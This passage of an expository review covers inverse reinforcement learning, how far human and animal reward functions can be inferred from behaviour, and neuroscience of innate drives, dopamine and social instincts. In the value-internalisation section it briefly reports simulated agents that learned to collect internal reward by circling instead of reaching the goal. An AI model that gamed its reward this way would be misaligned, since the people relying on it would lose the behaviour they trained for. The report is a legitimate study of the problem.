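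- *Information gain* measures how much is new. The total for trying an action N times in a state is ln(1 + N), so the first try adds 0.69 and the tenth adds only 0.10.
- *Empowerment* here is the most information that a player's choice of action can carry about the next state. It is ln 5, or 1.61, if five actions have five different and predictable results, and zero if all actions have the same result.

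People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, but people with higher information gain did not. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety (entropy) may be a better guide early in exploration and control (empowerment) a better guide later.

This is weak evidence about what people want. The researchers included the player's possessions in the state, so anyone who collects more things will pass through more states and have a higher entropy, whatever their motive. The artificial agents are a useful test because the researchers knew their rewards. Agents trained to increase entropy ended up with lower entropy than the other trained agents, so someone guessing their reward from what they achieved most of would have guessed wrong.

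*Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, an earlier comparison by Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), ranked the three quantities differently. They ran up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and Minecraft, and measured the overlap between the (heavily simplified) screen images that each agent saw and those that people saw. Across 26 combinations of agent and game, this overlap had a correlation of 0.89 with entropy, 0.79 with information gain and 0.66 with empowerment, compared with 0.67 for the game's own score. Some of the correlation probably comes from including an agent that did nothing, which scored close to the bottom on almost every measure. In Breakout, an agent that acted at random had the highest empowerment. Matusch and colleagues also didn't know what instructions the human players had received, so some players may have been trying to win and others just looking around.

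### Altruism in two groups of people

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied IRL to a social value. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each player has 60 seconds to make onion soup in one half of a kitchen. The player on the left has onions near the stove, but the player on the right has to walk a long way to fetch them. The left player can help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the halves, but this takes time the left player could spend scoring points. Participants didn't know that the other player was a computer program.

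In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The groups overlapped a great deal, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. The difference was statistically significant in that round but not in later ones.

The researchers then used IRL to learn a reward function for each group. Both functions gave a high reward for having onions in the pot, which is the aim of the game. The Latino group's function gave more reward than the White group's for an onion on the bridge and for the other player holding an onion. In six new kitchens, the agent with the Latino group's rewards still valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than the agent with the White group's rewards.

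In a harder test, a game about money, the agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent at each step, and both had unpredictable expenses. The agent with the Latino group's rewards donated more often. But Oliveira and colleagues had decided by hand that "the other player has an onion" corresponds to "the other agent has the resource", and that "onions in the pot" corresponds to "I have the resource". They also added a penalty for running out of money. The test shows that a difference in rewards can carry over to another task once a person has translated the features. Because the results compare only artificial agents, they don't show whether the participants would have donated in the same way.

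The difference between the groups is probably a learned norm. Oliveira and colleagues expected this difference because earlier research had found Latino culture in the United States to be more collectivist, and they present their method as a way to learn cultural values. Two groups of people presumably share most of their innate reward, so a difference between them is unlikely to reveal what that reward is.

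The similarities between the groups are harder to explain. Most people in both groups could have an innate wish to help, as Warneken and Tomasello's toddler may have had. But participants might also share onions because they were taught to be polite, or because the other player called for help every time it walked past the bridge with empty hands. IRL would assign a reward to sharing onions in each case.

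In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where the program gave onions to a randomly chosen half of them. In the third round, back on the easier side, those who had been helped shared about twice as much as they had in the first, while the amount the others shared hardly changed. Experiencing the long walk was therefore not enough to make people more generous. An innate reward function is unlikely to change within a minute, so the first round can't have measured a fixed innate reward for helping. People could still have an innate tendency to return favours, which being helped triggered, or they could have learned that one should return favours. The reward function would have to depend on history to fit either explanation, as it does in SWIRL.

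### What made these drives recoverable

All the studies that inferred a reward function used a very small world. The worm's state consists of two numbers, the maze has 127 places, and the mice in the arena have nine kinds of movement. Ashwood and colleagues fitted about 4,000 decisions in 20 minutes on a laptop, but they warn that learning a separate reward for each place may not work in larger environments. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models the movements of freely behaving mice as well as their routes through a maze, but shows inferred rewards only for the experiments with discrete states. Its formula for the reward uses the value function, which is too hard to compute in the continuous case.

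The researchers also decided in advance what forms a drive could take. In the maze, it had to be a preference for certain places or for moves between them, so a mouse's desire for company would have appeared as a preference for a particular corner. Brändle and colleagues compared empowerment with uncertainty, but acknowledge that other strategies, such as setting oneself a goal, might explain the same moves. Oliveira and colleagues engineered their features for one kitchen and leave learning more general ones to future work.

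Control over the animals' needs was just as important. Thirst is the clearest drive that any of these studies recovered, and because the researchers had caused it, they could tell that the water map was right. They had no similar way to check the explore map. A weaker version of this test is possible for hunger in everyday life, because people eat several times a day. If an algorithm inferred a reward for food from a year of video, an engineer could check whether that reward fell after each meal. Loneliness and curiosity would be harder to check, since a camera can't record when a person has had enough.

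## How does the brain's own reward system differ from what these methods return?

The methods so far mostly return a fixed number for each situation. Neuroscientists don't have a complete description of the brain's reward function, but they know enough to say it has a different form. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) review how neuroscience could help make AI safe and consider how someone might work out the brain's reward function.

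### Rewards that depend on the body

When a thirsty mouse gets a drop of water for pressing a lever, researchers usually call the water the reward. Mineault and colleagues point out that all rewards are internal. The water is an input, and the brain computes the reward signal from the water and the state of the body.

The brain's reward signal has many components, including rewards for food, water, sleep, sex, parental care, affection and social recognition. Many of them are *homeostatic*, meaning they fall as the body's need is met and can turn negative. Water stops being rewarding when thirst has gone, perhaps because the body can't store much of it, but food usually keeps some of its appeal after a full meal, and the body can store the surplus as fat.

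A full specification would therefore need to give, for each component, the signals it responds to and a curve showing how the reward changes with the need. It would also need to say how the components trade off against each other.

Suppose a glass of water has a value of 1.0 to a woman when she is thirsty and 0 after she has drunk three glasses. The effort of fetching a glass has a value of −0.5, so fetching and drinking one is 0.5 better than not drinking when she is thirsty and 0.5 worse after three glasses. If she is noisily rational with a temperature of 0.25, she fetches water 88% of the time when thirsty and 12% of the time after three glasses.

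Video doesn't record thirst. If a woman is thirsty at half of the recorded moments, the video shows her fetching water half of the time. An algorithm that fits one fixed reward then estimates the value of water at 0.5, equal to the effort of fetching it. That estimate is too low whenever she is thirsty and too high whenever she isn't. In a hot summer she might be thirsty 80% of the time and fetch water 73% of the time, and the algorithm would estimate its value at about 0.75.

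A robot with the summer reward would gain 0.25 from every glass it fetched, so it would never stop. An engineer could improve the estimate by including in the state how many glasses she has recently drunk, though the video would not show everything that makes her thirsty.

Reward also changes over a lifetime. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, write that factors such as puberty, body fat and dominance alter the relative strength of innate drives, and compare these changes to updating the variables in a computer program. By this analogy, one fixed function could still describe a person from childhood to old age if its inputs included factors such as hormone levels and fat reserves. An algorithm that learned from decades of home video without those inputs would average over the stages of life, just as it would average over thirst.

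Even the need for company may work like thirst. Harvard Gazette's *Is social connection a basic need like food, water* (2025) reports that researchers had long concentrated on the pleasure of social contact. A team studying the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, asked instead whether animals seek company to escape a bad feeling. They reasoned that since hunger neurons are active when an animal has no food, the neurons for social need should be active when it is alone. Studies of mice support this view. The Transmitter's *Hypothalamus* describes two opposing types of neuron in the hypothalamus that regulate the drive for social contact much as a thermostat regulates heat, and reports that touch affects one of them.

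Behaviour would not easily reveal whether a mouse gains 1 point from company or loses 1 point from isolation. The mouse would make the same choices either way, because the two rewards differ only in their zero point.

### The learning part and the steering part

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two parts. One, the *learning subsystem*, includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. It starts out much like an untrained neural network and builds a person's knowledge and skills from experience. Mineault and colleagues report his rough estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch.

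The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The genome specifies its circuits, which control reflexes and produce the innate rewards that train the rest of the brain. In LeCun's terms, the subsystem contains the intrinsic cost. It also has its own visual system, the superior colliculus. In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains that this area can respond to faces and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is.

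The strongest evidence for a division of this kind comes from atlases that classify the cells of the whole mouse brain by the genes they use. The atlases show the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Researchers had expected to find it in the cortex, where most complex thought takes place. Chen and Macosko argue that the cortex can work with many copies of a few cell types because it runs a general learning algorithm, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs its own circuitry. In rodents, experimenters have produced thirst, itch, nausea and something like the experience of isolation by stimulating specific groups of cells. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has made patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity.

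Chen and Macosko say that Byrnes inspired their division and helped them write the paper, so their interpretation is not independent support for his, although the cell counts are. The counts also don't measure how complicated the reward function is. Swallowing alone requires precise control of dozens of muscles, with constant adjustments for breathing, and is only one of hundreds of such behaviours. Much of the variety in the brainstem could serve reflexes like this and have little to do with reward.

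Some neuroscientists also dispute that the brain does reinforcement learning. In a discussion under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes agrees that the idea is controversial, and thinks much of the argument is about how broadly to define reinforcement learning. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that many dopamine neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets or now expects and what it expected before.

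### How can a fixed circuit respond to a friend's grief?

The woman gets a text message from a friend whose father has died, and she feels terrible. If an innate drive causes this feeling, a circuit in her hypothalamus or brainstem must have responded to the news. But those circuits don't process written language or represent concepts like "friend" and "father". She learned these concepts during her lifetime, and they exist as patterns of activity in her cortex. The genome can't specify a connection to the neurons that represent this friend, because they came to represent him only after she met him.

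Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem* in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. He says that "the brain learns the connection" is not a sufficient answer, because a learning algorithm needs some signal that indicates when it is right.

Baby geese are a simpler case. For a few hours on the day they hatch, they can "imprint" on a prominent object nearby, which they then follow around. The object is nearly always their mother, but geese have also imprinted on boots and boxes. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything vaguely like a mother. Whenever it fires, it trains a second circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. After those few hours, the second circuit stops learning, and the gosling gets reward for staying close to what that circuit recognises.

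If this is right, an IRL algorithm applied to recordings of a gosling following a boot would return a high reward for being near the boot. That would be accurate for this gosling, but the innate circuit contains nothing about boots. To describe the innate part, the algorithm would have to recover the crude detector, the hours in which the gosling learns and the reward for staying close.

Byrnes explains human reactions with similar parts in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). His first example is fear of spiders:

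1. An innate detector in the brainstem responds to small things that scuttle. It makes mistakes, since it also reacts to centipedes and may miss a spider that sits still.
2. A learned circuit, which he calls a *short-term predictor*, receives input from the cortex and tries to predict when the fear reaction will occur. After each error, its connections change so that the next prediction is better. Once it is reliable, its output can trigger the reaction, so a person can feel afraid on hearing that there is a spider behind them.
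3. The detector also forces the person to attend to the spider, and the predictor learns mainly at such moments. Otherwise, someone who was daydreaming about a holiday when a spider appeared might learn to be afraid of holidays.

Responding to other people's feelings takes a further step, because no detector in the brainstem can sense grief. Byrnes proposes that when someone notices or thinks of another person, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is probably the other person's. A predictor that has learned from the woman's own sadness can then respond to the idea of her friend's sadness. He calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*, which is much briefer and less deliberate than what people usually mean by empathy.

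In Byrnes's model, the reward also depends on whether the brain currently treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter seems, which shows up as physiological arousal. Roughly,

reward = arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

If the friend's apparent pleasure is −3, friendship is +1 and arousal is 2, the woman's reward is −6. If the message came from someone she hates, friendship might be −1, which would make the reward +6. Nothing in the formula refers to fathers or text messages. Learned predictors supply the circuit's inputs, so the circuit can be simple and innate.

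### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, according to how the brain classifies the other person and whether that person is thinking about us.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about us |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: we want them to be happy | Approval: we want them to like and admire us |
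| Enemy | Schadenfreude: we want them to suffer | Provocation: we want to pick a fight |

The rewards in the approval column need no extra circuit. People react strongly when someone makes eye contact or says "hey" to them, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about them, so a reward for the other person's pleasure becomes, in practice, a reward for being liked. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes uses this to explain why people seek status, follow the norms of those they admire and feel proud when nobody is watching. He thinks many people imagine how they look to others thousands of times a day because each thought brings a little reward.

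If he is right, IRL faces two difficulties beyond the missing state. The first is that thoughts alone can produce reward. Suppose the woman realises while washing up that a puzzling remark her boss made an hour ago was a compliment. The realisation produces the reward, but an algorithm given only the video can only attribute it to the washing up.

The same drive can also cause opposite behaviour. Someone who finds another person's suffering painful can relieve that pain by helping, but also by looking away or deciding that the sufferer deserved it. A passer-by who crosses the road to avoid a beggar may therefore feel more sympathy than one who walks straight past. An algorithm that counts only helping as evidence of sympathy would score both at zero.

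### What experiments support

Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors in his theory, fairly confident about the roles of attention and transient empathy, and much less sure of the particular social drives, which he calls oversimplified at best.

Besides the work on loneliness, Marblestone cites a circuit in the hypothalamus that controls mating by combining an animal's internal state with social contact, and circuits for laughter that researchers found by tickling rats. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. This suggests that even a small brain trains many separate predictors. None of these findings directly tests the rule for sympathy.

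Experiments on helping come closer. In one that Byrnes cites, rats freed other rats from restraints only when the two were on friendly terms, as his circuit predicts. But he notes that a simpler mechanism could explain the helping. Perhaps happy rats squeak in a certain way, and other rats find the squeak rewarding.

The weakest part of the theory is the neurons that are supposed to distinguish friends from enemies. Byrnes told a reader of *Social drives 2* that, as far as he knew, nobody had found them, and guessed that they were among hundreds of small, unstudied groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. He still called the theory a sketch in a 2026 preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, writes that the theory is "far from validated in its details" and that testing it properly would probably take large brain-mapping projects.

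Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special circuit because it results naturally from learning to predict reward. In his view, if the brain has learned that its own pain is bad and represents another person's pain similarly, some of the badness will carry over. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Watching someone else burn a hand doesn't burn your own, so he expects sympathy that arises only from this similarity to fade with experience. If Millidge is right, a learned cost function might not need a separate term for sympathy.

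### From innate reward to learned values

Mineault and colleagues call it an open question how rewards that the genome doesn't specify develop from those it does. The usual example is money, which could acquire value from the things it buys through ordinary reinforcement learning. They also report a speculation that the brain processes money with the same pathways as food, whose reward never quite falls to zero.

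Birdsong is the best-understood case. A young songbird memorises an older tutor's song, then practises thousands of times while its brain compares each attempt with the memory, to within milliseconds. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when the bird sings better than expected and pause when it sings worse. Suppose the bird expects a note to score 0.6 for similarity to the tutor's. A score of 0.8 gives a prediction error of +0.2, which makes the bird more likely to repeat what it just did, and a score of 0.5 gives an error of −0.1.

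The bird hears only its own voice during this practice, so the reward comes entirely from a comparison inside its brain. But when the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and the bird performs the song as it is instead of correcting it.

A songbird learns its standard for a good song from a tutor, but the tendency to adopt the tutor's song as the standard appears to be innate. Two birds with identical innate circuits and different tutors would find different songs rewarding. An algorithm that inferred rewards from their behaviour would return two reward functions, one for each song, and neither would include the innate tendency to copy a tutor. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people may acquire some values, such as aesthetic preferences, from others in a similar way.

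*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulates how a child might keep a parent's values after leaving home. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and receives a reward of −0.045 for each step forward. For the first 6,000 rounds, a simulated caregiver also gives it 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. Ignoring discounting, a four-step trip to the square yields a total reward of 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22. After the caregiver leaves, the same trip yields −0.18, and an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops going to the green square.

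People don't usually abandon everything their parents taught them as soon as the praise stops. To model this, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agent a second network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward. The agent's total reward is

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, which here is only a penalty for moving. Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the prediction replaces the caregiver's reward when the caregiver leaves. With the predicted reward added, the agent kept going to the green square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed.

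The internalised reward also helped in new situations. When agents trained with one obstacle faced five, those that went on learning from their internal reward did better than those that kept their existing behaviour, and about as well as agents with access to the caregiver's real reward. But when the network had learned from only a twelfth of the data, the agents learned to earn internal reward by going round in circles, and they reached the green square less often even as their internal reward rose.

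In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the goal. The agent could help by moving a boulder out of the way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that it internalised this behaviour too.

The simulation shows that internalisation can work, but it doesn't show that children's brains do it this way. It also assumes that the agent finds the caregiver's feedback rewarding, which is the kind of innate social drive Byrnes is trying to explain. Still, in both Byrnes's predictors and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's network, learning changes the reward signal itself as well as the agent's estimate of future reward. This complicates LeCun's division between a fixed cost and a trainable critic, because a circuit can be innate while much of what triggers it is learned.

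Suppose an observer arrives after the caregiver has left. Good IRL would show that the agent likes green squares and dislikes effort, but only the dislike of effort was there from the beginning. If the caregiver had praised the agent for reaching blue squares, the observer would have found that it liked blue squares.

Adults' behaviour combines innate reward, learning and culture. A woman who cooks for a friend may be hungry, want the friend to like her, and have grown up in a family that always fed its guests. An algorithm can give the evening a single high score and predict quite accurately that she will do it again, without estimating how much each factor contributed.

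### How large is the innate part?

Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as hundreds of small circuits, built from specialised cell types, that researchers will have to study one by one. They expect its reward function to be complicated because survival is complicated and an animal gets no second chance. Marblestone similarly says Byrnes's theory allows for hundreds or thousands of predictors and training signals.

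Byrnes expects dozens of innate drives, but thinks that a single circuit explains much of social life, from compassion to following fashion. He finds this elegant but admits that there was no particular reason to expect it, since there could just as well have been several such circuits. But he thinks play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared fall outside it, each with a separate circuit. So he mainly disagrees with the others about how much the one circuit can explain.

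A reader of *Social drives 2* questioned whether it explains why people enforce norms. If someone's friends admire honesty, wanting their approval gives her a reason to be honest. But it gives her a reason to punish liars only if her friends already see punishment as a sign that she values honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, as when one sister wants pizza and the other insists on sushi. Everyone then learns that anger shows what a person cares about, so someone whose friends admire honesty can win their approval by getting angry at liars. The reader found this plausible, but the explanation depends on how the brain comes to treat a friend as an enemy, which Byrnes said he had not worked out in detail.

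Researchers also disagree about how much innate drives explain compared with culture. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner argue that learning must play a substantial role because people in different societies find such different things rewarding, and they note that some parents encourage curiosity while others discourage it. Byrnes usually prefers to explain differences between adults by the strength of their innate drives, and cites research on heritability.

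These arguments involve different comparisons. Byrnes compares people within one country or culture, where genes could account for much of the difference between two neighbours even if both had learned most of their values from their society. Comparing societies has the opposite weakness, because it shows what varies but little of what everyone has in common. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of spicy food, which people in some places find painful, while people in others find food without spice bland. An algorithm that watched diners in both places would return opposite rewards for chilli, even if all of them had been born with the same response to it.

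## What evidence beyond behaviour could narrow the gap?

Two people may eat cake equally often although one enjoys it and the other eats it out of habit. Their brains presumably differ, and how they came to eat cake may differ too. A researcher who could record their brains, or who had watched them since childhood, might be able to tell which one enjoys it.

### Solving for reward from prediction errors

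Many dopamine neurons seem to signal a reward prediction error. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard algorithm for learning a value function from experience, the error after a step from state s to state s′ is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent expected V(s). It received the reward r and now expects V(s′), which γ discounts by one step. Anyone who knows δ, γ and both values can solve for the reward:

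r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

If δ is 0.3, γ is 0.9, the new state has a value of 0.5 and the old one had a value of 0.4, the reward is 0.3 − (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.4 = 0.25. Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to recover the brain's reward function in this way, without full IRL.

The equation contains no planner, so it also works for people who plan badly. If a dieter usually ate cake but r were higher for fruit, eating the cake would look like a mistake, provided we make the normative assumption that the brain's reward signal shows what is good for him.

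The main obstacle is the prediction, V. A meal worth 1 produces an error of 1 when it is a complete surprise and 0 when the person fully expects it. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) describes how each success raises the prediction, so that only a better reward can produce the same dopamine response again.

Prediction errors alone don't determine V. Take the two reward functions for the woman's dinner, without discounting. One gives her 0 for reaching the table and 1 for the meal, and the shaped one gives her 0.8 and 0.2. Once she knows what to expect, the kitchen has a value of 1 under both. The table has a value of 1 under the original function and 0.2 under the shaped one. Her prediction error on reaching the table is

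original: 0 + 1 − 1 = 0

shaped: 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0

Shaping changes the reward and the values by amounts that cancel, so it never changes the prediction error δ. Rearranging Cao and colleagues' formula shows that, for a noisily rational person who has finished learning, the average error after action a in state s is λ log π(a|s), where λ is the temperature. We can already learn π(a|s) from behaviour, so the errors add only λ. Knowing λ would tell us how much someone who takes fruit 73% of the time prefers it to cake, but not when the reward arrives.

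The researcher could settle the timing by also recording V, which may be found in the D1 medium spiny neurons of the striatum. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) studied how the mouse brain computes the TD error, and *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that these neurons are one of two types central to it. They respond more strongly to a smell once it predicts reward, as V should. Stimulating them caused a burst of firing in dopamine neurons followed by a delayed inhibition, even in untrained mice. This roughly subtracts the previous value from the present one. The balance between the burst and the inhibition may also set how long an animal will wait for a reward. Measuring γ would be valuable because reward inference is so sensitive to errors in the discount rate.

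However, the researchers bypassed r by stimulating the axons of the mice's dopamine neurons instead of giving the mice water. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton neuroscientist who was not involved, says it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

Solving for r gives a meaningless number if dopamine doesn't report δ, and some researchers dispute that it does. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) measured the subtle movements of mice whose heads were held still, and argue that dopamine may regulate performance instead. According to a rival theory called ANCCR, dopamine signals whether one event caused another, and the theory's author says the new circuit does not "totally rule out" it. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* reports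 evidence against ANCCR. Mice responded less to a cue when extra rewards arrived unannounced, but not when another cue announced them. TD learning can explain this, given a suitable model of how the mouse represents the wait between trials.

Dopamine signals also vary between neurons. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) study a form of learning that represents the whole spread of possible rewards as well as the average. In such a system, a reward of 0.5 could produce an error of +0.2 in a neuron whose predicted reward is 0.3 and −0.2 in one whose predicted reward is 0.7. A researcher would have to match each neuron with its own V.

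And r changes with the state of the body. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys to bid for juice in an auction where the best strategy was to bid what the juice was worth to them. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids. So the equation would give what juice was worth at that moment. To find out how its worth depends on thirst, a researcher would need recordings made at many levels of thirst.

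Neuroscientists usually run the calculation the other way. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, for example, sets a large reward to 1 and a small one to 1/5 or 1/14, depending on the monkey, then computes V and δ and checks how well δ matches the dopamine signal. This tests the theory when the reward is known. Mineault and colleagues note that most human brain-imaging studies use narrow tasks, such as gambling games, that are poorly suited to finding intrinsic rewards.

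### Fitting behaviour and brain activity together

An algorithm could also look for one reward function that predicts both an animal's behaviour and its neural activity. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) proposes training agents to learn rewards from behaviour and neural states together, but gives no algorithm. In most existing work, researchers infer the reward from behaviour and only then look for it in the brain, as Yamaguchi and colleagues suggested doing at the end of their worm study.

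In *NeuRL*, Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues (2022) studied two rats that had to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds until they felt a vibration, then let go within 0.6 seconds to earn sugar water. The researchers first used the rats' behaviour to infer a reward for holding on or letting go at each moment. They then trained a neural network to predict that reward from the firing of about 30 neurons in an area that helps to plan movements. They used the predicted rewards to calculate when each rat would let go, to the nearest 0.2 seconds. These calculations were right in 36% of trials for one rat and 44% for the other, compared with 21% and 34% for a network that predicted actions directly from the neurons.

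So an inferred reward can help interpret brain activity. But the algorithm didn't use the neural recordings to choose the reward function, so the result is as ambiguous as any other reward inferred from behaviour. A method that fitted both behaviour and neural recordings would reject a reward function that predicted the rats' actions but not their prediction errors. Mineault and colleagues think this approach is underexplored and could reduce the ambiguity of IRL and its dependence on assumptions about rationality. It still couldn't distinguish reward functions that differ only by reward shaping, unless the recordings also included the animal's value estimates (V) or were made before the animal had learned what to expect.

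Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine needs similar care. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023) found that dopamine rises and falls as mice move about, even when nobody gives them a reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared inferred rewards with dopamine in 159 movement sequences from this experiment. The correlation was highest when it modelled the reward for each movement as a skewed distribution instead of a single number. But the test treats dopamine as the reward r. If dopamine is the error δ, both dopamine and the inferred reward should be higher on average for movements that a mouse often chooses, so the two could be correlated even if the inferred reward were wrong.

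Brain recordings might be more useful for checking beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) infers from an animal's actions what it assumes about its task, which gives neuroscientists specific beliefs to look for in the recordings. If they could confirm such beliefs there, they could tell a woman who has forgotten the soup from one who doesn't mind being hungry.

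### Comparing brains with trained networks

The cortex may learn by minimising its own cost function, such as the error in predicting what it will see next. To identify that function, researchers train artificial networks on different cost functions and show the same pictures or films to the networks and to people in a brain scanner. They then fit a regression that predicts brain activity from each network's internal activity. If networks trained on one cost function predict brain activity best, that function is a candidate for the one the cortex minimises.

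Comparing networks with the brain has not worked well for telling objectives apart. Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain. Mineault and colleagues plotted its scores for vision on nine datasets and found them flat over six years, although the networks had become much better at other things. They suggest three explanations: the networks may be too alike, the scores may not discriminate between them, and small changes in the scoring can alter the ranking. In one study they cite, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke no German, so the match can't mean that their brains were translating German.

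*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision networks with the brain activity of ten people who had watched over 1,000 three-second clips. V-JEPA 2, a video model built on LeCun's joint embedding architecture, scored highest overall. For most brain regions, however, the data still could not clearly separate the best network from several others. The top networks included one that had learned to match images with captions and one that had learned to reconstruct scenes in 3D. By the regression measure, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so this measure could hardly have shown that another network was better.

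Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. Each visual area in one person's brain resembles some areas of another person's brain more than others, and this profile of similarities is much the same in everyone. A network that models an area properly should have the same profile. Most of the tied networks failed the test, including V-JEPA 2 for most regions, and no network matched the profiles as well as another brain did.

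That is progress in telling networks apart, but it doesn't yet isolate the objective, because the networks also differ in design and training data. A group of 26 networks allows a cleaner comparison because they had the same design and training images and differed only in their task. However, they all predicted brain activity worse than the rest.

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found a similar trade-off in predicting human behaviour. More flexible fitting improved the predictions but made it harder to identify the right model. As one remedy, it suggests choosing stimuli for which the models make different predictions, much as Amin and Singh's algorithm chose informative mazes.

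The most encouraging result concerns a drive, and comes from zebrafish larvae. When a larva's head is fixed in place and swimming gets it nowhere, it swims for a while, gives up, and later tries again. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, trained simulated fish with different intrinsic rewards and compared them with recordings of the whole brain, about 300,000 cells. Agents with four standard forms of curiosity ended up always swimming or always resting. The fifth reward was

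r = |ε̂ − ε|

Here ε measures how much the agent's current predictions differ from those it learned while swimming freely, and ε̂ is a running average of ε. With this reward, the agents kept switching between effort and rest as real larvae do, and their internal activity matched nearly all of the brain activity that any model could be expected to explain.

So brain data can separate rival drives when agents with those drives behave differently enough. But the researchers designed the winning reward with this behaviour in mind. They also included a penalty for effort, and gave the agents earlier training that rewarded them for resting at the right time. A reward nobody has thought of might fit the data just as well.

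*Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* applies inverse reinforcement learning to neurons, so it does not need a list of candidate objectives. It treats a network's activity as behaviour and infers which patterns of activity score well under the network's objective. But this gives the objective of a circuit, which can be quite different from the animal's.

### Wiring diagrams and cell types

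If the value terms in δ reach dopamine neurons from the striatum, r must reach them by some route too. A *connectome*, a map of the connections between neurons, could show which cells might supply it. Mineault and colleagues suggest using connectomes to find the parts of the cortex that send signals to dopamine areas, as candidate sources of learned rewards. Inputs from the hypothalamus would be better candidates for sources of innate rewards. This could help us determine whether money is a learned value or part of the innate reward, which we can't tell from the warehouse worker's Saturdays.

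Such work is furthest along in fruit flies, which have a published whole-brain connectome. Researchers have traced several components of the fly's reward system. They have also combined wiring data, trained networks and experiments on living flies to estimate every stage of processing behind particular behaviours. No mammal had a whole-brain connectome when Mineault and colleagues wrote in 2024.

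Cell atlases of the mouse brain show that most genetic variety among neurons lies below the cortex, so researchers can look there for innate drives. But an atlas only lists cell types. It doesn't show what makes a cell fire or how much its firing matters compared with hunger. Mineault and colleagues say that researchers would need large genetic studies of many reward-related behaviours, probably in several species, to connect genes with reward functions.

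Recent work on social need in mice illustrates what anatomy can add. Experimenters can switch on each of two opposing cell types separately and see whether the mouse works to keep it on or to turn it off. This helps show whether mice seek company because it is rewarding or because isolation is unpleasant, which their ordinary choices can't reveal. The work also identifies touch as an input to social need, whereas an engineer who had only video of people greeting each other might have based the cost function's loneliness term on faces.

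### Watching an agent learn

A man who smiles at his payslip once had no idea what money was. A film of his life from birth would show which things pleased him the first time he encountered them and which came to please him only after they had led to something else.

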